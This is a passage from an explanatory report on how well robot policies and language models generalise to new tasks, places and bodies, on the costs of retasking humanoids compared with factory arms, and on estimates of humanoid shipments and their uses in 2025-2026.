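The language models did surprisingly well compared with the VLAs. In 901 trials that paired a language model with a VLA on the same task, the language model made more progress in 394, the VLA in 265, and they tied in the other 242. On average, the language models led by 5.3 percentage points of progress. Claude Opus 5.5 led the VLAs it faced by 12.1 points and GPT-6 Astra led by 11.0, while Grok 4.7 trailed by 7.5.

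The language models also ranked first on all three types of robot in the Open Track. GPT-6 Astra came first on the Franka, a research-grade arm, and Claude Opus 5.5 on the SO-101, a low-cost arm, and the YAM, a rig with two arms. The SO-101 result is less reliable. Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly split the test sites into two halves and ranked the systems separately in each. For the SO-101, the two rankings put only 59% of pairs of systems in the same order, compared with the 50% expected by chance. For the other two robots, the figure was about 85%.

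The rankings depend on completed tasks, but the 901 paired trials compared only progress. A system that grasps a drawer handle makes more progress than one that misses it, even if neither opens the drawer. The language models were also much slower than the VLAs, because every movement needed a request to a company's servers. They controlled only arms on fixed or wheeled mounts, so they did not have to keep a humanoid upright.

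The VLAs had data from each type of robot, but the language models did at least as well overall with a written description. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI may have included robot data in their training, so we can't be sure these arms were new to their models. Still, if general models keep improving, robots may become better at unfamiliar tasks without anyone collecting more demonstrations, at least where speed isn't important.

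### Why new instructions cause trouble

A VLA can recognise every word of an instruction and still do the wrong thing. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces this to an imbalance in the training data. One recording of a task contains many pairs of images and movements, but usually only one instruction. The network can therefore learn to predict most of the movements from the images, making little use of the words.

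If every recording of a certain kitchen counter shows a robot moving the bowl to the sink, the network can reduce its training error by learning to move the bowl whenever that counter appears. If someone then asks for the cup, the robot may move the bowl again because it has memorised a routine and not learned what the instruction means.

Xu and colleagues tested this in simulation with a benchmark called LIBERO-PRO. In one version of the test, the scene stays the same but the instruction names a different object in it. The model π0.5, fine-tuned on data for the benchmark, succeeded in 0% or 1% of trials in each of four groups of tasks. When the instruction stayed the same and the objects swapped places, it succeeded in up to 38% of trials.

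π0.5 handled new objects far better in another simulated test, which randomly varied the layouts, camera viewpoints and instructions so that a model had to use the instructions to succeed. It succeeded in 84% of trials with objects from its training data, 70% with new objects, and 50% when both the objects and the surroundings were new.

The problem may be partly fixable. Xu and colleagues propose training the action expert on images and movements first and adding the instructions afterwards. Trained this way, the best version of their model succeeded in 12% to 62% of trials when the instruction named a different object. They have an interest in promoting their own method, and success in simulation may not carry over to real robots. But the improvement suggests that the problem comes partly from how developers train these models, not only from how much data they have.

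The simulation also offers some support for the language models' results in RoboColosseum. A system in which a language model writes programs for the robot succeeded in 14% to 18% of the trials with changed instructions in the three groups where it was tested, well ahead of π0.5. The language model has to read the request to write a program, so it can't rely as easily on a memorised movement.

### Tasks missing from the training data

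The most direct claims about new tasks come from the companies. In April 2026, Physical Intelligence reported that its model π0.7 could do tasks not in its training data. The company called this "the first signs of compositional generalization", meaning that the model combines skills from different tasks to do something new. For example, a robot that has learned to pull out drawers and put food into containers already has most of the movements needed to load an air fryer. The company attributes the advance mainly to how it trained the model rather than to the network's design, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

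In the air fryer test, the robot succeeded in 5% of attempts without instructions and in 95% when people guided it, according to Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026). The large gap suggests that the robot mostly lacked a plan, which a person, or perhaps a language model, can supply with much less effort than new demonstrations would take. π0.7 also can't carry out a long series of actions from a single general command. To make toast, for instance, it needs someone to give it each step.

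Physical Intelligence also had π0.7 fold laundry on a robot for which it had no laundry data. The company presents this as transfer between bodies without further training. The model could draw on data from other robots folding laundry, so this is good evidence that skills can move from one body to another, but weaker evidence that a model can do a job that no robot in its data has done.

Outsiders can't easily check either result. Exame notes that no benchmark for such claims is widely accepted, and that Physical Intelligence made its comparisons with its own earlier models. It is also hard to prove that a task is missing from a large, varied training set. A search for "air fryer" would find recordings with that label, but not every recording of an appliance with a basket that slides out like a drawer.

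Li Yuan (2026), in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, describes Generalist's demonstrations with GEN-1.5. Researchers taught a robot to sweep toy blocks into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with a banana. The robot laid the banana sideways against the table and swept with it. When the researchers gave it a dustpan instead, it pushed the blocks onto the pan with its other hand, lifted the pan and tipped them into the bowl.

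The goal stayed the same in each case, but the robot had to use a new tool, and the dustpan also required a different series of movements, so the robot did more than repeat a memorised motion. However, GEN-1.5 was trained on a very large collection of examples of people handling objects, which could easily include someone using a dustpan. A demonstration also shows only that the robot can do a task, and we would need repeated trials to know how often it succeeds.

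Li Yuan reports that Generalist compares giving GEN-1.5 a single short demonstration of a task to reminding the model of something it can almost do already. This matches the air fryer result, since in both cases the new task worked when somebody showed or told the robot how to use skills it mostly had.

### New tasks after training

Robot arms do much better when developers train a model for the new job. The other part of RoboColosseum, the Fine-tune Track, tested this on 20 tasks, five for each of four types of robot. For each task, the team recorded 100 demonstrations by teleoperation and fine-tuned all five VLAs on them. Each model then made 25 attempts.

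The team recorded the demonstrations at the test site with the same robot and objects, so only details such as the objects' exact positions could vary in the test. The Fine-tune Track measures how well a model learns a new task, and can't show whether the model could do the task without training on it.

The table gives the percentage of attempts in which each model completed the whole task, averaged over the five tasks for that robot. The last column gives the average progress on the G1, a humanoid made by Unitree.

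| Model | SO-101 arm | Franka arm | Two-armed YAM | G1 humanoid | Progress on G1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 77.6% | 84.0% | 93.6% | 0% | 16.3% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 82.4% | 42.4% | 20.0% | 0% | 22.7% |
| MolmoAct2 | 59.2% | 54.4% | 49.6% | 0% | 19.8% |
| G0.5 | 40.0% | 16.0% | 75.2% | 0% | 13.3% |
| LingBot-VLA v2 | 36.8% | 40.8% | 30.4% | 0% | 23.2% |

π0.5 learned a wide range of jobs on the arms. On the YAM it swept up tissues, emptied a microwave and cleared a table without a single failure. On the Franka it put a towel in a basket in 24 of 25 attempts. Two years ago this would have taken far more data, if Figure was right in early 2025 that a single new behaviour needed either hours of expert programming or thousands of demonstrations.

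Other models learned some tasks well and others not at all. On the Franka, LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in all 25 attempts but never got a marker into a pen holder. MolmoAct2 put the marker in the holder 22 times but never opened the drawer. The evaluators also had to stop two tests on the YAM for safety, one of them after a single attempt. An owner would therefore have to test each new job separately, even with a model that had just learned a similar one.

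A model's performance before fine-tuning was a poor guide to how well it would learn. π0.5 ranked last among the five VLAs on the Franka in the Open Track, but first after fine-tuning. Nguyen and colleagues caution that the reversal may have several causes, because the two parts of the study used different tasks, starting versions of the models and ranking measures.

The results on the humanoid, the G1, were far worse. In homes in Malaysia, it had to put a plate in a rack, carry a light box to a table, fold a towel, load a washing machine and hang up a set of keys. The five models made 625 attempts in total and never completed a task.

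Each model failed all 125 attempts, 25 on each of five tasks, which puts its average success rate below about 2.4% at the usual 95% confidence level. For any single task, 25 failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 11% at the same confidence level. Most of the tasks had five scored steps, and the first was usually to walk forward, so the average partial progress of 13% to 23% amounts to roughly one step.

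The G1's results don't show that humanoids cannot learn such tasks. The robot had simple grippers instead of hands, and most of its jobs combined handling objects with walking, turning or squatting, while the robot arms in the comparison worked at a table. Nguyen and colleagues note that each robot had different tasks and surroundings, so the robot's body can't account for the whole difference. Five tasks are also a small sample of what a humanoid might do. With better hands, a model designed for it and an enormous amount of human video, Figure's robot completed more than half of its attempts at chores that involved its whole body. But Figure chose the chores and scored the attempts itself, whereas the G1's results are public and independent.

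### How much of the problem is solved

Today's robots can partly handle new places and new objects if they have already learned the job. The best evidence is Figure's control experiment, which shows that broad pretraining helps with exactly these changes. But a robot that fails almost half the time in a new home would still need a person nearby, and its success rate is far below the 99.7% reliability of factory lines.

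Progress with new bodies is more limited. Skills can transfer between robot arms, and a general language model can make some progress with an arm from a written description. Neither result shows that a developer could load one company's policy onto another company's humanoid and have it walk and work.

Getting robots to do new tasks is still a mostly unsolved problem. Robots can do some short jobs without training on demonstrations of them, if the jobs combine familiar movements and someone supplies the steps. There is no good public evidence that a robot can reliably complete an arbitrary new job from one instruction. Physical Intelligence opened its newest models to outside developers six months after announcing π0.7, and the procedure it offers them for a new application is still to upload data and fine-tune.

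## Is it easier to give a humanoid a new job than a factory arm?

A humanoid is easier to move to a new job than a factory arm when the job is in another part of the building and suits the humanoid's existing hands. When the new job is within the arm's reach, the arm may be just as easy to reassign if it has cameras and a learned policy. In the best independent test, robot arms learned new tasks far better than a humanoid did. For either machine, training the policy is only part of the work, and software can do little to reduce much of the rest.

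### What has to change

Suppose a robot loads bearings into a lathe, and its owner now wants it to pack finished bearings into boxes on the other side of the hall. The new job may require changes to the robot's body, its gripper, its program, the layout of the workplace, the safety approval and the work of the people nearby.

To move a factory arm, someone would have to unbolt it and fix it to the floor again, whereas a humanoid could walk over. Toyota's Canadian plant is leasing seven Digits, the humanoid made by Agility Robotics, to carry bins of car parts to and from conveyor belts and robotic carts. Semafor's *Toyota deploys Agility humanoids at Canadian plant* notes that the Digits move more freely than the arms that assemble cars. Mounting an arm on a trolley, as Nguyen and colleagues did with two of their three types, gives it some of the same freedom. New software can send a humanoid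 to another room but can't make it stronger. Sacra's investor profile, *Agility Robotics*, links stacking pallets and loading trucks to new versions of Digit that lift up to 70 pounds (32 kg) and run for four hours, so those jobs depend on new hardware.

Factories usually fit an arm with a gripper chosen for the part it will handle. The German company Schunk sells more than 1,000 types of gripper with two parallel jaws, according to Rodney Brooks's *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025). Makers of humanoids hope that one pair of hands can replace most of these grippers, but Brooks says that nobody has yet made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use. Brooks began building humanoids at MIT in 1992 and now makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he competes with the companies he criticises. Better software can help a robot use its gripper well, for instance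 by approaching a part from another side, but it can't widen the jaws or turn them into a suction cup.

The program is the only thing that new software can replace completely. An engineer reprograms a conventional arm by entering new positions and movements, while developers change a learned policy by collecting data and fine-tuning it. Either way, the result is a file that the operator can load onto any identical machine.

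Software can also replace some workplace fixtures. A conventional program needs clamps and trays to hold parts in place because it repeats the same movements wherever the part is. A policy that uses camera images can adjust to a part that lies slightly to one side, whether it controls an arm or a humanoid. But software can't replace a well-placed table or good radio coverage, and BMW had to add barriers and better 5G for Figure's robot.

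City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that small factories that often change what they make tend to leave loading to people, because a fixed arm can't simply keep working after the line is retooled. The article presents this work, along with handling soft packages that ordinary arms handle badly, as the main opportunity for humanoids. A camera-guided arm might also suit some of these factories.

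The arm is safer, at least for now, because a fence keeps people away from it and it can't fall over. Brooks advises people to stay three metres from a full-size walking robot. Today's humanoids keep their balance with powerful motors, and if one falls, its legs can swing hard into whatever is near. A robot twice as tall has about eight times the mass, so the apparent safety of small humanoids is a poor guide to the danger of full-size ones. Software can make falls rarer, but a robot on two legs may still fall if it loses power.

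A reader who appears to work for Agility replied to Brooks that industry already accepts robots in enclosed work cells, so humanoids need no special treatment in the short term. The reader called 24 months a conservative estimate for when a robot could safely leave the cell. This is a reasonable answer about safety, but a humanoid in a cell loses much of the benefit of walking.

Humanoids strong enough for heavy loads were still considered too unreliable to work autonomously around people when Toyota signed its lease, according to *Toyota contracts seven Agility humanoid robots for Canadian factory*. A later podcast summary by StationLM describes Digit V5 as the first humanoid certified for working with people, but this is a second-hand claim. Even a certified robot may need another assessment for a new job, because it may be safe with plastic bins but not with knives or hot oil.

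People also have to bring materials, clear jams and decide what to do with a damaged part. A new job brings unfamiliar failures, so the staff have to learn too. Toyota tested Digit for a year before it leased the seven robots. A software update can reduce how often a robot needs help, but somebody has to be there until it rarely needs any.

### The case for the human shape

Figure's chief executive describes the choice as between millions of kinds of robot, each with its own task, and a single humanoid that does millions of tasks. Doors, stairs, shelves and hand tools suit the human body, so a human-shaped robot should need fewer changes to the building. Its maker can also produce one design in large numbers instead of designing a machine for every job. Once one robot has learned a skill, the maker can copy that skill to the others.

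Figure has shown that one humanoid can learn two very different jobs. It took a robot that had been turning parcels in a logistics setting and trained it to fold towels. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* says that only the dataset changed, while the robot, the network design and the training settings stayed the same. A fixed arm on a parcel line would have been little use in a laundry room. But Figure gives neither the success rate nor the amount of data it needed, so it is unclear how well the robot folds towels or how much work the retraining took.

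The human shape is expensive if the robot does only one job. Desai (2026), in *Agility Robotics Is Going Public at $2.5 Billion*, estimates that a humanoid moves a warehouse bin for about 53 cents, compared with 60 cents for a person and 3.5 cents for a purpose-built mobile robot. These numbers are rough because Desai uses an estimated price for an earlier version of Agility's Digit and the speed of another company's wheeled robot, and the purpose-built machine's figure is for picking items, a slightly different task.

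On the same estimates, a humanoid costs about 126,000 dollars a year and the purpose-built robot 22,800, so a warehouse could have five of the simpler machines for the price of one humanoid. The humanoid could still be the better purchase in a building with many small jobs, none of which would keep a dedicated machine busy. But there is little public evidence that buyers use the versatility they are paying extra for. Desai found no customer account of a single Digit doing several jobs in the same building.

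### What copying saves

Suppose that teaching a new job costs $C$ once, and that setting up each robot for it costs $s$. For $N$ robots the total is $C + Ns$, so the cost per robot is

$$\frac{C}{N} + s$$

Copying a skill spreads the work of teaching it over more robots, but the setup work for each robot stays the same. The table shows this for an invented example in which teaching takes 200 hours of work and setup takes 20 hours per robot.

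| Robots | Teaching, hours per robot | Setup, hours per robot | Total, hours per robot | Total for the fleet, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 20 | 220 | 220 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 400 |
| 100 | 2 | 20 | 22 | 2,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 20 | 20.2 | 20,200 |

Teaching and setup take the same amount of work when $N = C/s$, which is ten robots here. In a much larger fleet, reducing the teaching work saves little. With 1,000 robots, eliminating it would save only 1% of the total work, while halving the setup time would save almost half.

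$N$ counts only the robots that move to the same new job. If the operator divides 1,000 robots evenly among 50 new jobs, and each job takes 200 hours to teach, those 200 hours are spread over only 20 robots. The total per robot is then 30 hours, compared with 20.2 if all 1,000 move to the same job.

The formula applies to factory arms too, since a factory can copy a program between identical arms in identical cells. In a large fleet, the humanoid has an advantage only if its setup time per robot is lower. Suppose an arm's new job takes 40 hours to program, plus 60 hours per cell to fit new grippers and clamps. A single arm then takes 100 hours, while a single humanoid takes 220. With four machines, both take 70 hours per machine, and with more than four, the humanoid takes less time. But if each humanoid needs another 60 hours for barriers, calibration and testing, the arm takes less time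 for a fleet of any size.

Whether a humanoid is cheaper to retask in large numbers depends mostly on $s$, and companies publish far less about it than about $C$.

### What teaching costs

MIDAS, a method developed at Carnegie Mellon University, requires only one human demonstration to teach a robot. Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues describe it in *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026). They fine-tune Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model on that demonstration. After this fine-tuning, the robot often approaches the right object and tries the steps in the right order, but it fumbles the grasps.

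Next, the robot practises by itself. The π0.5 model stays fixed, and a small added network alters the movements it outputs. A second network, the critic, learns to estimate how well each movement will turn out. The robot loses a point at every step until the task is finished, so the critic learns to rate movements higher if they lead to quick success. Training then shifts the small network towards those movements. Successes are rare at first, so the method makes them a larger share of the critic's training data than they are of the robot's attempts.

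Kowshik and colleagues tried this in simulation on ten long household tasks. The original π0.5 failed at all of them. After one demonstration, it succeeded in 33.5% of attempts on average, and this rose to 91.2% after practice. When it practiced without a demonstration, it never succeeded, presumably because it had no successes to learn from.

They also tested the method on a real rig with two YAM arms. One task was to put a green block and a blue block into the correct containers, and practice raised the success rate from 40% to 67%. The other was to put a knife and a donut on a plate, and the rate rose from 27% to 80% after five to six hours. Each percentage comes from only 15 attempts, so the improvement with the blocks could easily be chance, though the larger one probably isn't. Even at 80%, the robot fails one time in five, so someone would still need to watch it.

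It isn't clear whether the six hours of practice belong in $C$ or in $s$. If the improved policy works at every workplace, one robot can practise for all of them. But in simulation, practised skills depended heavily on the objects and their arrangement. When Kowshik and colleagues swapped the starting positions of two objects, the average success rate on the five tasks they tested fell from 89% to 0%. Replacing an object with a differently shaped one of the same kind reduced the average from 92.5% to 29% on four other tasks, though results varied widely between tasks.

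When Kowshik and colleagues gradually widened the range of starting positions in practice, the policy handled large shifts almost as well as one trained on 50 demonstrations, but it still couldn't learn a new way of grasping. If each workplace differs enough to need its own practice, the hours of practice become part of $s$, although a thousand robots could practise at the same time and finish in an afternoon.

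Practice can also require human work beyond the single demonstration. After every attempt, someone or something has to put the objects back and judge whether the robot succeeded. A person could do both, or engineers could build equipment for it, but either would add to the cost of each new job.

### What it took in a factory

ZhaoFeng Mechanical, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, has put humanoids from Leju Robotics on a working production line. City News Service reports that 15 of the Kuavo robots now serve 15 workstations and handle more than ten types of part. They couldn't hold the parts steadily until they had done about 15,000 training grasps, with repeated changes to the grip force and the model.

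The company could presumably copy much of that learning from one Kuavo to the next. Conditions in the factory also caused problems, as oil stains, changing light and people walking past interfered with the robots. According to City News Service, a model scores between 30 and 60 after training in simulation, and about 80 with data from a training ground. Only data from the production line brings the success rate above 98%. The article doesn't explain how these scores relate to the success rate, but it implies that a new factory may have to collect some of its own data, even if the robots arrive with a trained policy.

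The Kuavo robots take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part. A skilled worker takes about 15 seconds, and a fixed arm can take as little as 10. The formula for retasking cost leaves out this slower pace, which costs the factory money for as long as the job lasts. ZhaoFeng wants to cut the robots' time to 15 seconds.

A 98% success rate also leaves plenty of work for people. It means one failure in every 50 parts, or about one every half hour for a robot at this speed. If all 15 robots ran at once, there would be a failure every two minutes. Staff would have to deal with any that the robots couldn't correct themselves.

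City News Service says that the robots ran for about 1,000 hours in a year and loaded more than 60,000 parts. At their present speed, 60,000 parts would take a little over 600 hours, so the 1,000 hours are probably the total for all the robots. Each robot would then have worked for less than 100 hours, or roughly two working weeks. That is enough to show that they can do the job, but it is weak evidence about wear or how well they would keep up a full shift.

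ZhaoFeng's robots have been adapted to different parts and workstations, which is more than most public demonstrations show. But they still do one kind of work, picking up parts with an inner diameter of 80 to 120 millimetres and loading them into machines. City News Service expects it to be at least eight years before humanoids take on highly technical car-making jobs such as welding, painting or assembling wiring. A factory arm can already weld or paint if engineers give it the right tool and cell.

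*Toyota contracts seven Agility humanoid robots for Canadian factory* quotes Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, as saying that the cost of deployment "can be more than the price of the robot by a lot". He has no obvious reason to exaggerate, since high deployment costs make his product harder to sell. He added that AI tools reduce the time it takes to configure a robot and get it to work well enough.

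Velagapudi didn't say how much of the cost recurs with each robot. Some of it is probably incurred once per site, such as the cost of linking the robots to the warehouse's software, so a customer with seven robots would pay much more per robot than one with 700. But if most of the cost comes from calibrating and testing each robot, a bigger order would lower the cost per robot far less.

### The argument from touch

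Brooks thinks today's humanoids will never become dexterous, however much companies spend on training them. He expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. His main reason is that people rely on touch for skilled work, and the companies were training their robots mostly on video, which doesn't record touch.

He points to an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, she drops a match and takes about four times as long, even though she can still see and feel the forces in her muscles. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip, and no robot hand has nearly as many.

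Neural networks learned to transcribe speech, label images and write text once they had enough data, and makers of humanoids can argue that the networks should learn dexterity the same way. Brooks replies that engineers in those fields already knew what to record. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a sound people need to understand speech, cameras store pictures in a form that suits human eyes, and people had been writing language down for thousands of years. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch and play it back.

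Brooks also doubts that the networks are learning the right kind of thing. Most robot policies map sensor readings directly to the next movement. People seem to follow a plan for the whole task and adjust it by touch as they go, and he thinks a dexterous robot would have to learn to do both.

To record the missing information, Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT built a glove with a robot hand fixed about 10 centimetres from the wearer's own. When the wearer moves a finger, the robot's finger moves too. Touch sensors on the robot hand record its contact with the object, while the wearer feels resistance at the joints. The demonstrations therefore contain touch data from the same hand that will later do the job. Brooks considers this a step in the right direction, although the glove doesn't record the forces in the wearer's arm.

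Companies have also begun to give robots a sense of touch. When Brooks wrote his essay, Figure and Tesla were promoting training from video alone, but Figure's third robot has touch sensors in its fingertips. This suggests that the company doesn't expect cameras to be enough for every job. Brooks's argument is strongest against robots that learn only from ordinary video, and he told one reader that he didn't object to adding other kinds of sensor.

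Figure's trial in 30 homes is the best evidence for human video, since pretraining on it raised the success rate from about 9% to 56%. But the trial tested chores that rely little on touch. Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks and the author of the "Humanoid Olympic" list, had already explained why towels suit current methods. A robot can pinch and release them with little force and see whether it is holding the cloth, and errors of one to three centimetres don't matter. Figure's scoring allowed errors of about that size. The trial shows that video helps with such chores, but not whether a robot could light a match.

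The robot in MIDAS improved its grasps by trying movements and learning which ones worked, so it didn't need a demonstration that recorded the right forces. This is also only a partial answer, because the tasks again allowed a fair amount of error and the robot couldn't learn a new grasp this way.

A reader of the essay pointed out that Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch, has a job. Brooks replied that she works as a law clerk, and that factory work and nursing require very different dexterity from hers. He said that nobody without touch could reach into a bag, recognise several objects without seeing them and pull out the one they want, as he does.

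Poor dexterity is a bigger problem for a humanoid than for a factory arm, because engineers can choose a job and a tool for the arm that don't require dexterity. Companies that ship parcels have changed their packaging to suit suction cups. A humanoid meant to take over human jobs as they are has to handle whatever objects a person would. If its owner redesigns the objects and fits special grippers, the robot may work well, but the next job could require more changes.

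### Is the body or the model general?

The learned models that run on humanoids also run on ordinary arms. The model can therefore be separated from the human shape, though advocates of humanoids tend to treat the two as one package. Kowshik and colleagues taught a π0.5 model new tasks on two arms fixed to a rig, with no head or legs.

A human-shaped body alone doesn't make a policy general. In Figure's trial, the same humanoid did badly when its model had no pretraining on human video.

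After fine-tuning, π0.5 did far better on the two-armed rig in RoboColosseum than on the G1 humanoid, but it is unclear how much of the gap came from the robots' bodies, because the tasks and places also differed. The method of recording demonstrations may also have contributed. Operators steered the two-armed rig by moving a matching device by hand, while on the G1 they used a virtual-reality headset and a ready-made whole-body controller, which could have made good demonstrations harder to produce.

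No model in that study was best on all four robots. Agreement between the model rankings across the robots was only 0.24, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). A buyer therefore can't assume that the best model for one robot will also be best for another. Differences between the tasks may also explain part of the low agreement.

The evidence fits the view that a robot's variety of skills comes mostly from its model, and that its body determines where and on which objects it can use them. Legs let a robot reach jobs that a fixed arm can't, but at a workbench they only give it more to control. For work within reach of a fixed spot, two arms with cameras and suitable grippers may be easier to retask than a humanoid.

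Learned models might therefore make it possible to give some existing industrial robots new work. Factories have about 5 million of these robots, and more than half of the new ones go into handling and machine tending, where the arm usually already has a gripper. With cameras, a fast enough computer and a controller that accepts the computer's commands, such an arm could perhaps learn to sort rejects or pack boxes when it isn't loading a machine.

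This is still conjecture for most factory arms. RoboColosseum used a low-cost arm, a research arm and a light two-armed rig, which aren't typical of heavy industry. The best average, π0.5's 93.6% on the two-armed rig, is well below factory reliability. Software could let an arm do more jobs in its cell, but the arm would still be fixed in place behind its fence, and a welding robot would need a different tool before it could pick anything up.

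Brooks expects humanoids and factory arms to converge. He predicts that in fifteen years, robots sold as humanoids will have wheels, one to three arms, and often simple grippers or suction cups. Many will be specialised for particular jobs. If he is right, the number of human-shaped robots will be a poor measure of how many machines an operator could give new work.

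## How many humanoids are there, and what do they do?

Makers have shipped more than 50,000 humanoids since the start of 2025. Most are used for entertainment, research or collecting training data, and fewer than one in five has gone to a factory or warehouse. The robots with regular jobs mostly do one job each. In the best-documented deployments, no owner has moved a robot from one real job to another.

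### The counts

No public register lists humanoid robots, so the totals come from research firms that estimate how many each maker has shipped. For 2025, the London consultancy Omdia estimated about 13,000, according to *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (Ngo, 2026). Counterpoint Research estimated 16,000 in *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026), and the research firm IDC estimated about 18,000, according to CGTN (2026).

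Makers then shipped more robots in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted over 22,000 in those six months. Smart Analytics Global, a Californian firm, counted about 19,100, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). The last column of the table shows what remains after subtracting the two biggest makers.

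| Research firm | 2025, all makers | First half of 2026, all makers | AgiBot | Unitree | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omdia | about 13,000 | no figure | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| Smart Analytics Global | no figure | about 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | about 4,800 |
| Counterpoint | 16,000 | over 22,000 | 9,700 | over 7,000 | about 5,000 |
| IDC | about 18,000 | nearly 25,000 | over 8,600 | about 5,000 | about 11,000 |

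Chinese companies make nearly all the robots, with more than 97% of the market by Smart Analytics Global's count and 95% by IDC's. All the makers outside China, including Tesla, Figure, Agility and 1X, therefore shipped fewer than 600 robots together in half a year by the first count, or about 1,200 by the second. Most of the robots also stay in China, where customers bought over 85% of them according to Smart Analytics Global and 78% according to IDC.

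Makers shipped over 16,000 humanoids from July to September 2026, bringing the year's total to more than 38,000, according to the latest Counterpoint figures, reported in ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Adding Counterpoint's 16,000 for 2025 gives about 54,000 robots in 21 months. This sum leaves out robots shipped before 2025 and includes any that have since broken down or gone into storage.

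### Why the counts differ

The gap between IDC and the other two firms comes entirely from the smaller makers. IDC counts fewer robots from AgiBot and Unitree than Counterpoint does, but about twice as many from everyone else. It may have found makers that the others missed, or it may use a broader definition of a humanoid.

The number of humanoids depends heavily on which machines are counted. The Chinese start-up Noetix sells Bumi, a humanoid that is 94 centimetres tall and costs 9,998 yuan (about $1,380). Counterpoint says that products like Bumi are designed for conversation and lively movement rather than for doing tasks. Counterpoint's account of the market also includes the Galbot S1, a wheeled machine with two arms that handles heavy loads in factories and warehouses. A total that includes both is a poor measure of how much work the robots could do. Only 1,300 of the roughly 5,200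 humanoids that AgiBot shipped in 2025 were full-size, according to the IDC report that CGTN describes.

Companies' own figures tend to be higher than outside estimates. Omdia estimated that Unitree shipped 4,200 humanoids in 2025, according to Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026), but Unitree announced more than 5,500. Omdia, IDC and Counterpoint all rank AgiBot first for that year, while Unitree says in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, *招股说明书* (2026), that it shipped the most humanoids in the world.

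Unitree's prospectus gives sales of 5,632 humanoids from 2023 to 2025, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). That fits with more than 5,500 shipments in 2025 only if Unitree sold very few in 2023 and 2024, or hadn't yet recorded some of the 2025 shipments as sales.

The highest shipment figure for the first half of 2026 comes from a Chinese industry group, the Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance. It claims that Chinese makers alone shipped over 30,000 humanoids, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). That is at least 5,000 more than any of the research firms estimated for the whole world. The alliance promotes uses for humanoids, so it has a reason to count generously, and the lower estimates seem safer.

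Some counts include robots that stay with their maker. Counterpoint gave Tesla nearly 5% of the 2025 total, or up to 800 robots, although Tesla was not selling Optimus. Omdia put Tesla among companies with 150 to 500 robots each. Morgan Stanley's forecasts for China leave out prototypes, trial units and robots for internal use, according to an article on the website of the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026).

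None of these totals measures deployment, meaning the number of robots that do regular work for a buyer. Counterpoint reported 16,000 "installations" for 2025, but it seems to use that word to mean shipments. It later forecast more than 50,000 shipments for 2026 and called this growth of 210%, which implies about 16,000 shipments in 2025.

In November 2025 the Shenzhen company UBTECH released a video of hundreds of its Walker S2 humanoids walking in formation into shipping containers. Ngo reports that Figure's chief executive called the footage fake, and that UBTECH replied that he didn't understand Chinese manufacturing. Even if the video is genuine, it shows robots on their way to customers, not how the customers used them.

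AgiBot says it had produced 20,000 humanoids by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Counterpoint's estimates of its shipments since the start of 2025 add up to about 19,500. The two figures are close, so AgiBot probably doesn't have a large stock of unshipped robots, though Counterpoint may have relied partly on the company's own numbers.

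### Shows, laboratories and factories

Counterpoint Research and Smart Analytics Global appear to disagree about what the robots are used for. Counterpoint says entertainment and performance, together with research and data production, made up more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026. Service and guidance, such as showing visitors around or handing over goods in a shop, made up about 19%, manufacturing 13%, and warehousing and logistics 5%. Smart Analytics Global says "industrial and commercial applications" made up more than 70%, up from about 50% a year earlier.

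If that 70% were all factory and warehouse work, it would amount to more than 13,000 robots, but Counterpoint's manufacturing and logistics categories contain only about 4,000.

Different definitions of "commercial" could explain most of the gap. A firm that rents out robots to dance at shop openings is a commercial customer, and so is a company that buys robots to record training data. Counterpoint's manufacturing, logistics and service categories total 37%. Counting about half of the entertainment, research and data robots as commercial too would raise that to Smart Analytics Global's 70%.

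But this explanation may be wrong. TechRepublic doesn't give the firm's definition, but it reports that Smart Analytics Global contrasts AgiBot's industrial and commercial customers with Unitree's, many of whom use their robots for research, education and performances. That suggests the firm puts performances in a separate category. The two firms may therefore really disagree, but we can't tell from the published figures.

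Counterpoint's figures are more useful for estimating how many humanoids work in factories because they separate factories from shops and stages, and IDC's results are similar. According to Koetsier, IDC found that about 69% of the robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres (which presumably collect training data for robots). That share was 83.8% the year before, so a larger share now goes to other uses.

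Parks, shops and similar sites accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter, while robots in manufacturing and logistics were still at the proof-of-concept stage, ITHome reports. AgiBot's robots at the Chimelong theme parks in southern China should number about 1,000 by the end of 2026. A photograph in Global Times shows one of them demonstrating the tea ceremony.

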